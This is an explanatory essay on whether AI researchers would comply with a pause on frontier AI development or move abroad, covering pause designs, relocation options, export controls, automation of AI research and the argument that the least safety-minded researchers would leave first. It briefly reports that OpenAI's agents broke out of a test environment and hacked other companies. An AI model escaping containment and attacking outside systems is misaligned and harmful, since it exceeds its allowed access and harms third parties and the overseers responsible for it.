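# Would AI researchers comply with a development pause or move abroad?

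## What a pause would ask of AI researchers and how they could respond

A pause in AI development is a binding halt or limit on building AI models more capable than current ones. One government could impose it, or several could agree on it. Its purpose is to give safety research time to catch up with capability research. Proposals for a pause target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind.

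Whether a pause would provide that time depends partly on the researchers and engineers who train the models. Much of what they know about making large training runs succeed is unwritten, and they can take it with them to another job or country. If a pause covers only some countries (the paused jurisdictions), researchers who want to continue could move to others where the work is still legal (the unpaused jurisdictions). People disagree about how many would move and whether that would be enough to matter. The answer depends first on what the pause would forbid, and people use the word for at least three different arrangements.

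### Three arrangements that people call a pause

The loosest form of pause is a company's voluntary delay of its own work. It binds nobody outside the company, so it is not strictly a pause, but frontier developers have tried it, and the details show which jobs a halt would affect. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to work on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already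 moved. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. Customers kept access to every existing model.

Under a delay of this kind, researchers keep the same employer but change tasks. Those who object can resign and legally do their old work for a competitor, which may be in the same city. The interruption can also be short. Anthropic's was initially six weeks, to be extended if the company is dissatisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Earlier in the year, OpenAI had stopped model training for a time after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

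A national law would also prevent researchers from continuing the work at a domestic competitor. The United States has no such law, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a milder one based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build its successors, and a limit on the pace of the frontier itself. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a newly trained model for capabilities research. According to Rojas, Amodei recommends a wait of at least 60 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. The limit on pace would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A company that met the standard could train again. A stricter statute could forbid every training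 run above a fixed size for a fixed term, with no way to earn an exemption, which is probably closer to what most people mean by a "pause".

Under either version, researchers could still legally study the safety of existing models, build products on them, and do academic work with small ones. This work could still be interesting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers do not. In 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause, he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

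The hard case is research that makes training more efficient. It needs only small experiments, but it makes the next frontier model cheaper to build once the halt ends, or immediately for anyone the halt doesn't cover. A law that defined forbidden work by the size of the training run would allow this research, while one that defined it by purpose would forbid it but require inspectors to judge what an experiment was for. No legislature has yet chosen between these definitions, and the choice could determine whether a large share of the workforce is covered.

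A verified agreement among several countries could forbid the same work as a national law, but it would apply in more countries and be checked by inspection. In his September essay, Amodei distinguishes coordination among democracies, which would leave China free to continue, from global coordination that includes authoritarian governments. He treats embedded evaluators with employee-like access as the main way to check any commitment, and cites as a precedent the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators would make forbidden work harder to hide. If every country with a frontier developer signed, a researcher who wanted to continue would have to find a country outside the agreement, and then the chips, money and colleagues to start again there.

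### The people a pause would affect

Frontier developers employ few people relative to the attention they receive. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That count includes sales, legal and office staff as well as the people who train models. The transfer of "more than 100" people is a rough guide to how many employees a pause would affect directly. If Anthropic could present a move of that size as a real contribution to slowing down, the teams whose daily work a pause would forbid probably number in the hundreds or low thousands at a company like this.

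Frontier AI researchers are also concentrated in a few places. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, lists its head office in San Francisco, where OpenAI is also based. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and also has staff in California. The leading Chinese developers are mostly in Beijing and Hangzhou. An American law would therefore reach most of the frontier workforce outside China, though how far it applied to an American company's employees in London would depend on its wording.

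Many AI researchers in the United States took their first degrees in other countries, including many in China and India. Companywide headcounts don't show how many did so at each developer, and migration data mostly describe published researchers in general. Moving to a country is easier for someone who already holds its passport, speaks its language and has family there. A researcher whose visa depends on a particular job might also have to leave the United States if a pause ended that job, whatever he or she thought of the pause.

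### The possible responses

A researcher whose work became illegal could respond in at least six ways, and people arguing about a "brain drain" often treat several of them as one.

| Response | What the researcher does | Does the forbidden work go on? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to permitted work | Takes up safety, security, applications or small-scale academic research, perhaps with the same employer | No | Legal |
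| Leave the field | Takes leave, retires or finds a job outside AI | No | Legal |
| Continue in secret | Carries on inside the paused jurisdiction | Yes, at home | Illegal |
| Help a team abroad without moving | Advises, reviews code or shares results with a developer in an unpaused jurisdiction | Yes, abroad | Depends on whether the law covers knowledge and services sent abroad |
| Relocate alone | Joins a developer in an unpaused jurisdiction | Yes, abroad | Often legal, unless the law follows citizens abroad or restricts know-how |
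| Relocate with colleagues or an employer | Moves as part of a team or a whole company | Yes, abroad | As for a lone move, plus any export controls on chips and model weights |

Compliance here means stopping the forbidden work, for whatever reason. Someone who switches to safety research complies, and so does someone who leaves for a hedge fund. The other four responses continue the work and count as non-compliance, even where they are legal. For example, an engineer who resigns, moves abroad and helps train a larger model there may break no law, but the effect on the pause is much the same as if the engineer had continued at home, apart from the time and resources lost in the move.

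Relocation therefore means only moving to another country to continue work that is forbidden at home. A researcher who leaves San Francisco for a safety institute in London has emigrated but still complied with the pause, as has one who loses a job and visa and goes home to teach. Counts of people who cross borders will include both, so they overstate how many researchers move to evade the pause. They also miss people who help a foreign team remotely, who need no visa and leave little trace.

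A researcher who moves abroad alone adds labor and some knowledge to an existing team. A group that has worked together can also bring a working understanding of how the parts of a training process fit together, and might be able to start a team where there was none. An entire company is harder to move than an individual or a group. Its data centers, investors and customers stay where they are, and a company with shares on an American exchange, as Anthropic has had since November 19, could hardly leave unnoticed.

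Which of these options is worth the trouble depends on the form of the pause. Under a voluntary delay, researchers don't need to emigrate to keep doing frontier work, because they can join a rival firm that hasn't paused. If one country imposes a pause by law, moving abroad is the obvious way around it. Under an agreement that covers every country with a frontier developer, those determined to continue would mainly have to work in secret or move to a country that had not signed. Few people would move their family because of a six-week pause, but a pause of a year or two is long enough to change career plans, and an open-ended one is even more likely to do so.

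### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Company leaders have moved much closer to supporting a slowdown, but most stop short of a pause. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Over the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for an international framework to slow development. Amodei followed with an essay in September, both because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI and because the escape of OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly supported him.

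They supported "pacing", which Amodei said explicitly does not mean halting model training. Connor Martin, a national security fellow quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, traces the choice of word to a "collective fatalism" in the industry. If someone will eventually build the technology anyway, an indefinite pause looks impractical, and the most anyone can do is slow development. Martin also describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all slow down but none wants to go first without some assurance that the others will follow.

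In his November essay Amodei went further, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. On December 6, he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as calling the chances of such a pause "very low", especially the chances of keeping it in place for long, and adding that "we should try". The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports his estimate that a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

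The two statements are only partly consistent. Chinese participation would meet the worry about authoritarian states building powerful AI first, but it would not address the lost benefits or whether safe development is possible without stopping. Amodei may have softened his position within the week, or he may think a global pause so improbable that agreeing to one in principle commits him to little. He expects instead a slowdown from several causes at once: regulation in the democracies, export controls on chips and tighter security to hold China back, some restraint by Beijing for its own political reasons, and a few negotiated limits.

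The condition about China follows from how small the American lead is. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage of the November essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). An American pause longer than that could give Chinese developers the lead even if no researchers moved. Company leaders reject a pause by the United States alone, under which researchers could also leave to join a capable developer abroad. The pause Amodei would accept would rule out China as a place to continue the work.

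Governments are mostly further from supporting a pause. President Trump dismissed the September warnings as "negative forces", Geo News reported, and several Republicans said that regulation could let China win. On September 29 the president and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Britain has shown more interest in an international arrangement. According to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to win agreement on a global AI safety regime. Amodei has backed the effort.

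Stated intentions have not reliably predicted even what AI companies do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's October filing as a sign that it would do little pacing on its own beyond admitting evaluators. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed pretraining. The same caution applies to individual researchers. Stated preferences are what people say in surveys that they would do or consider doing, with nothing at stake. Observed behavior is what job, publication or resignation records show they did, with a salary, a visa and a family at stake. No government has yet halted frontier AI development, and no published survey appears to have asked AI researchers what they would do if one did, so both kinds of evidence come from situations that only resemble a pause.

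## The case that most would comply and the case that enough would leave

Without direct evidence of how researchers would respond to a pause, people make predictions based on researchers' incentives. They reach opposite conclusions partly because they are estimating different things. Those who expect compliance ask what a typical researcher would do, while those who expect the pause to fail ask how few researchers could continue frontier work somewhere else. Both could be right, because even if 95% of researchers stopped, the other 5% might be enough to continue the work.

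### Why most researchers would probably stop

A frontier developer's management, rather than its individual researchers, decides whether a large training run goes ahead. A company with offices, bank accounts and a stock-market listing would almost certainly halt its runs when the law took effect. Its staff could then comply by coming to work and accepting a different assignment, as dozens at Anthropic did this fall. To carry on, a researcher would have to find a foreign employer, get a visa, move a household and possibly break the law, and most people put off much easier things.

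Anyone who broke the law could lose a very well-paid job and the chance of another at an American company. Foreign nationals could also lose the right to live in the country. People mostly obey laws when they have this much to lose, even laws they dislike, and many AI researchers might not dislike this one. Many AI company employees signed the summer's petition for a slowdown, although surveys of the wider field give a more mixed picture. Some of the most senior people agree with the petitioners. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki hasn't said what he would do under a ban, but it would be awkward for someone who has publicly asked for binding rules to move abroad to escape them.

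A researcher could support the international slowdown the petition asks for and still resent an American pause that left Chinese developers free to continue. Support for a coordinated slowdown is therefore better evidence about whether researchers would comply with an international agreement than about whether they would comply with a national law.

Family ties and local jobs would keep many of those who did object from moving abroad. Researchers in their thirties and forties often have partners with careers of their own, children in school and parents who need help. There would still be plenty of legal AI work in San Francisco during a pause, so an objector there could change jobs without moving. Employees with valuable shares can afford to move abroad, but they can also afford to take a year off and wait for the pause to end.

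The need for chips is probably the most important restraint on moving abroad. Unlike a mathematician, a frontier AI researcher needs a very large data center, a team to run it, and the data, code and testing tools an employer has built up over years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use AI, lists computing power as one of the limits on progress and predicts that it will matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A researcher who left alone would lose most of these resources, and as long as advanced chips stay scarce outside the paused countries, only a handful of foreign employers could offer anything comparable.

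The same OpenAI account gives a small example of how a research organization responds when it loses access to one line of work. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI had heard from researchers who were finding other uses for the chips.

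These figures describe chips rather than careers, and the restriction came from an employer and covered one class of model. Still, they fit the expectation that researchers would mostly turn to the nearest permitted work. They also suggest that high compliance might not be enough, because the nearest permitted work was training other models. A law that covered only the largest training runs would similarly leave smaller ones permitted.

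### Why a few departures might be enough

The case for departure begins with the claim that many researchers live where they do because they can work at the frontier of AI there. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) found that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. They study Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and take this as a sign that the United States remains an attractive place to do frontier work. An American pause would remove much of that attraction but leave the visa delays and climate of suspicion that they also describe. We therefore can't use the high proportion who stayed while frontier work was legal to estimate how many would stay once it was forbidden.

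Researchers also have more opportunities abroad now. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, China offered few opportunities to do world-leading AI research five or ten years ago. Chinese companies now train frontier models, and researchers from China can work there in their first language. A pause would give these companies an unusual chance to recruit, because hundreds of experienced people would lose their usual work in the same week. Some of them believe the next few years of AI development will be the most important work of their lives, and might not want to spend those years on something else.

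If an American pause covered 5,000 researchers and engineers across all the frontier developers, even 98% compliance would leave 100 people who didn't comply. About 200 people signed the paper in which DeepSeek presented R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. A hundred experienced leavers could make up half of a team that size.

Researchers who moved abroad would come from different companies and specialties and scatter among several employers, each with its own code and methods. Some would be easy to replace, but others would know things few people know, such as why a large training run became unstable and how to rescue it, or which promising ideas had already failed at great expense. One person can remember a list of failures and pass it on to a hundred colleagues, which can save a rival months of experiments. This is why people who worry about departures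 aren't very reassured by a high average rate of compliance. Some of them add that the people who left would be the ones least worried about catastrophe, which would affect how the work was done abroad as well as how fast.

However, this kind of know-how can only bring a foreign developer up to the point where the paused companies stopped. To go further, the leavers would have to do new research with whatever chips they had in their new jobs. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, the know-how could save them roughly that much time at most, and less as they closed the gap by themselves. Departures would therefore matter most in the first few months of a pause, when leavers would have the most to teach.

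Researchers can also share their know-how with foreign teams without moving abroad. An engineer in San Francisco could spend an hour on a video call reviewing a foreign team's training plan and save it from an expensive mistake. That would weaken the pause, and the engineer would keep their house, visa and job. Know-how can also leave an American company without anyone moving far. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and the founders from Meta already worked there. Mistral became a serious business but hasn't caught up with the leading American companies, which suggests that good researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of chips.

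A national pause could fail even if nearly everyone obeyed it, if the few who didn't had rare knowledge and found an employer with enough chips. In online discussions of AI governance, some people go further and conclude that national rules can't work, because risky research will move to wherever the rules are weakest. That goes too far, because researchers are less mobile than their ideas and the research also depends on data centers.

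### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin is the best-known example of what one researcher who moves can do. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and then a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers written with some of the most influential researchers in the field. He went back to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the company has raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. Many American startups now build their products on Kimi and other Chinese open-weight models.

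Yang was one of ten people, out of a sample of 100, who left for Chinese institutions. The ten were unusually influential. Two founded startups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at some of China's top universities. Counting people alone puts the American loss at 10%, which probably understates it.

Yang's career is weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a pause, though. We know about him because Moonshot succeeded, and we rarely hear about researchers who went home and achieved little. No American law had stopped his work, so his move can't show how people respond to a ban. He was also returning to the country where he grew up, with contacts from its leading technical university, advantages that an American engineer who doesn't speak Chinese would lack. Moonshot also needed investors, chips and many engineers to build Kimi, and most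 of those engineers were already in China.

It is also unclear what would have happened without Yang. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and made his money running a Chinese hedge fund. His company reached the same rank as Moonshot without an American-trained founder. If Yang had stayed in Pittsburgh, Chinese investors might have backed someone else, and China's AI companies might have been slightly weaker as a group or much the same. Yang's case shows that a single researcher can start an important company in a country that already has nearly everything else the company needs.

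### Whether a whole company could leave

A company that moved abroad as a whole would damage a pause far more than individual researchers leaving, because it would take its team, code and models with it. AI companies have hinted at leaving over regulation before. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned in a letter that SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI still operates in both places, and neither warning was about leaving the United States, which would be much harder.

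*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains how hard it would be for a company to move abroad. It argues that a company that moved its head office to another country but kept renting American data centers would still be within reach of the American government. To escape, the company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including the model weights.

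The president could block much of this without asking Congress. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood expects that loss of control over frontier AI would qualify, and that an order could cover funds, equipment and model weights. Breaking either law can lead to prison.

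A company couldn't move abroad quietly either. Smugglers tend to move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. Banks, cloud providers and shipping firms that helped would risk prosecution.

The remaining option is to abandon the American assets and start again. Redwood thinks a company that did this would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Most of the data centers it relied on would be in the United States, and the US government could press chip manufacturers everywhere to refuse it new supplies. It would lose its American investors and its access to nearly every large bank, because those banks want to do business in the United States, and it would struggle to pay salaries. If it secretly took its model weights, the sudden appearance of a very capable model without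 a long training run would reveal that it had.

The final step in the argument is that a president would use these powers. Redwood notes that the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in its 2025 AI Action Plan, and that both parties have supported restrictions on chip exports. It expects the government to block even a move to an allied country. This step is less certain than the others, since the current administration has been fairly relaxed about selling chips abroad. Redwood replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies, and that the government can stop them later but would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

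That reply is more convincing for a pause than for the general case. A government that had just imposed a halt would be watching for companies trying to get around it, and a successful escape would defeat its policy and give away the American lead. Companies would also have a good reason to stay, since most versions of a pause would let them keep selling their existing models, and fleeing would put their customers at risk. If Redwood is right, companies that threatened to leave the country over a pause would mostly be bluffing.

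The argument is much weaker for individuals, as Redwood partly concedes. It says that these measures "probably don't prevent individuals leaving with their private money", and relies instead on the claim that the expertise in their heads is "probably insufficient to compete with other US-based companies". In Redwood's scenario those companies are still advancing quickly, but during a pause they would have stopped. Former employees abroad would still be slowed by a shortage of chips and money, but they would have the whole pause to overtake them. It is also harder for a government to act against gradual resignations than against the public departure of a famous company.

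### How much individual researchers still matter

All of these arguments treat skilled people as scarce, which they clearly were when Yang founded Moonshot in 2023. AI systems now do a large share of the work of building AI, which changes the value of a researcher who leaves.

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how far AI has automated its model development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories and had Claude judge how automated each one was. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. Leading a task means roughly that the AI does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude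 was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself. Claude models both studied and graded the tasks, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the rise over six months is too large to be only a grading error.

By OpenAI's measure, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked by mid-August. In November, it reported that agents could complete without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

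Junior researchers are already losing some of their value to employers. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information for *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Senior people have lost less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides frontier model development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. Agents have advanced further in engineering. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning is only a tiny part of agents' output. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

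AI assistance's effect on overall progress is less certain than its effect on daily work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. It falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

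Automation could make the loss of researchers who move abroad matter less. If agents do most of the coding, debugging and monitoring, an engineer who is good at those things has less to offer a foreign employer. Someone who left OpenAI would also lose access to its internal models and the chips that run its agents. Research labor is also only one input to AI progress. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

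If progress rises as a fixed power of research labor, and doubling progress takes five times the labor, the exponent is log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43. A foreign developer that gained 10% more labor from departures would then progress about 4% faster (1.1^0.43 ≈ 1.04). Anthropic itself estimated that doubling progress would take roughly 40 times the labor, which would reduce the gain to about 2%. This rough calculation treats all labor as alike, which is reasonably accurate for an average engineer but not for someone who knows how to avoid a failed training run that would set a foreign developer back half a year.

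Automation could also make a small team abroad far more productive. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more, with human review becoming the bottleneck. A few senior researchers would then direct an enormous amount of machine labor, and the 100 leavers in the earlier example would be much closer to a complete frontier developer, without having to persuade hundreds of engineers to join them. The same would be true of a small group that continued in secret at home.

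They would need a lot of money, though. In August, the top 10% of agent users in OpenAI's research organization each used more than $7,000 of AI a day at public prices. A hundred people working at that rate for 250 days a year would spend at least $175 million on agents, not counting any training. A rich company or a government could pay that. The team would also need good models. A pause on training wouldn't necessarily stop people abroad from using existing ones, so the team might rent American models, if the companies would still sell to it, or download Chinese ones.

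Which effect was larger would probably depend on chips. If chips were plentiful, a few good researchers with many agents could make a lot of progress. If they were scarce, the agents would compete with training runs for hardware, and extra expertise would add little. The balance could also change during the pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, less than a year away. A halt would presumably delay that in the countries that observed it, but a developer elsewhere might need American researchers badly in the first year and hardly at all in the third.

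### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how many researchers live in the United States mainly because the frontier work is there. If only a small minority do, family, pay and inertia will keep most researchers in place through a pause. If a large share do, past retention rates are a poor guide, because they were measured while that work was available. Evidence from fields where governments stopped the work would help more than further counts of who has stayed in AI.

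It also matters how much the people who leave know that foreign developers don't. The compliance view is stronger if that knowledge is spread across large teams, so that no small group could take it abroad, while the departure view depends on a few people holding most of it. Chinese developers may also already know nearly everything important and mainly lack chips. That possibility doesn't fit either view very well, since departures would then make little difference to the outcome.

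The two sides also make different assumptions about the law. Someone who expects limits on computing power abroad and enforceable rules against exporting know-how can believe the pause would hold even though a few hundred researchers might leave, while someone who expects neither will worry about losing a few dozen. Both sides will have to revise their estimates as AI takes over more of the judgment that senior researchers still provide. If AI takes over most of that judgment before a pause begins, control of chips and model weights will matter much more than where researchers live.

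## The argument that the least worried researchers would leave first

Critics of a pause worry about who would leave as well as how many. They expect the researchers least afraid of a catastrophe to go first, so that a pause would do more damage than if it lost the same number of people at random. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers with a safety concern (a belief that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe that ought to change how it is developed) have less desire to continue forbidden work.
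2. Researchers who relocate are therefore less concerned, on average, than those who stay.
3. Developers in unpaused jurisdictions gain skilled people who care less about risk.
4. Those developers become less careful as a result.

The conclusion also depends on how careful the foreign developers were to begin with. Newcomers who care little about risk could lower the standards of a cautious company, but they may be no less careful than the existing staff of a reckless one.

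### Where the argument comes from

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose, contains probably the best-known version of the argument. Belrose wrote it for a week of debate about pausing AI in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who work on AI risk discuss it. The essay assumed that only some countries would pause, and predicted a "brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to developers based in countries that did not. Some of them might not have to move, because they could work remotely.

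The prediction took up two sentences in a list of ten likely consequences, and Belrose gave no separate evidence for it. Belrose made similar predictions elsewhere in the list. Illegal projects inside the paused countries would presumably care less about safety than legal ones. Governments that hadn't paused would take the opportunity to attract AI investment, and Belrose expected their countries to be less safety-conscious too. Belrose added that some of the predictions were probably wrong. The essay's main objection to a pause was that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on advanced models, and a pause would leave them with only the old ones. Belrose's overall case could therefore still hold if the selection argument failed.

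One commenter on the essay argued that the main question was whether other countries would join the pause. Another pointed out that companies could relocate easily only if governments treated AI as important but not exceptional. Belrose also predicted that paused countries might be tempted to go to war over AI projects elsewhere. A government considering war over those projects would be very unlikely to let its own researchers go abroad to work on them.

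*Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading side would stop for slightly less time than its lead. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for almost two years and still finish first. This proposal helps to separate the loss of skill from the loss of caution. Researchers who moved to China would shorten the available time by helping Chinese developers catch up, however much they worried about safety. Their attitudes would matter only if they also changed how carefully the Chinese developers worked.

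People make much the same argument about companies. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the leading developers as trapped, because any company that stops "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". In online discussions, some people have proposed a strong moral stigma against AI research as a remedy because, unlike a national law, it could follow researchers across borders. But a stigma might make the selection effect worse, because it would mainly deter people who cared about the moral objection.

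### An example with invented numbers

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a pause covers 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are concerned and 600 are not. If 2% of the concerned researchers and 10% of the unconcerned ones leave, the departures are 8 concerned researchers and 60 unconcerned ones.

| | Concerned | Unconcerned | Total | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |
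| Leave | 8 | 60 | 68 | 12% |
| Stay | 392 | 540 | 932 | 42% |

The leavers are much less concerned than the original workforce, while the stayers are only slightly more concerned. The odds that a leaver is concerned equal the odds in the original workforce multiplied by the ratio of the concerned group's leaving rate to the unconcerned group's. In this example, they are (400/600) × (2%/10%), or about 0.13, which is 2 concerned leavers for every 15 unconcerned ones. The mix of leavers would be the same if both rates were ten times lower.

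The share of leavers who are concerned depends heavily on the makeup of the original workforce. If 80% of the workforce were concerned, the same leaving rates would produce 16 concerned leavers and 20 unconcerned ones, so 44% of the leavers would be concerned. Some frontier developers may be closer to this mix than to the one in the table. Concern is common even outside the companies. Over half of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

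Now suppose that all 68 leavers from the table join a destination with 2,000 researchers. If 20% of those researchers were concerned to begin with, the share falls to 19.7%. If only 5% were concerned, it rises to 5.2%, because even this unusually relaxed group of Americans is more worried than its new colleagues. In general, if *L* leavers join *N* researchers, the share changes by

*L* / (*N* + *L*) × (share of leavers concerned − share of destination concerned).

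The first fraction is about 3% here, so the average hardly changes in either case. Whether it rises or falls depends on whether the destination started above or below 12%. The last step of the argument can therefore be wrong even if the first two are correct.

Relocation therefore lowers average concern most in places that are already careful. If an American pause didn't cover London, for example, and Google DeepMind's staff there were as worried as their chief executive, unconcerned Americans moving there would bring the average down. People who make the selection argument usually have a careless destination in mind, where newcomers might leave the average unchanged or raise it.

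A careless developer that hired the leavers could still become more dangerous, because it could reach dangerous capabilities sooner even if it became no more careless. The 68 experienced recruits, including the eight concerned ones, would enlarge its workforce by 3.4% and bring their know-how with them.

Averages also count everyone equally, although some people at a company have more influence than others. Suppose a committee of ten at the foreign developer decides when a model is safe enough to train further, and two of its members are concerned. If a famous American recruit who isn't concerned replaces one of those two, the concerned share of the committee falls from 20% to 10%. That senior appointment would then matter more to safety than the other 67 arrivals combined. A concerned recruit could instead replace one of the other eight members, which would raise the share to 30%.

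### Whether concern decides who leaves

The example assumes that unconcerned researchers are five times as likely to leave, but no one has measured the real ratio. It is reasonable to expect some difference, because researchers who think a pause might prevent a catastrophe have a reason to obey it besides fear of punishment. But the ratio could be much smaller than five to one.

Many people who are extremely worried about AI now do frontier work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes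 the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Researchers who do work they consider dangerous may believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing. A pause would weaken that excuse, and they could well obey a law that stopped their competitors too. Still, their behavior shows that concern doesn't reliably keep people from doing such work.

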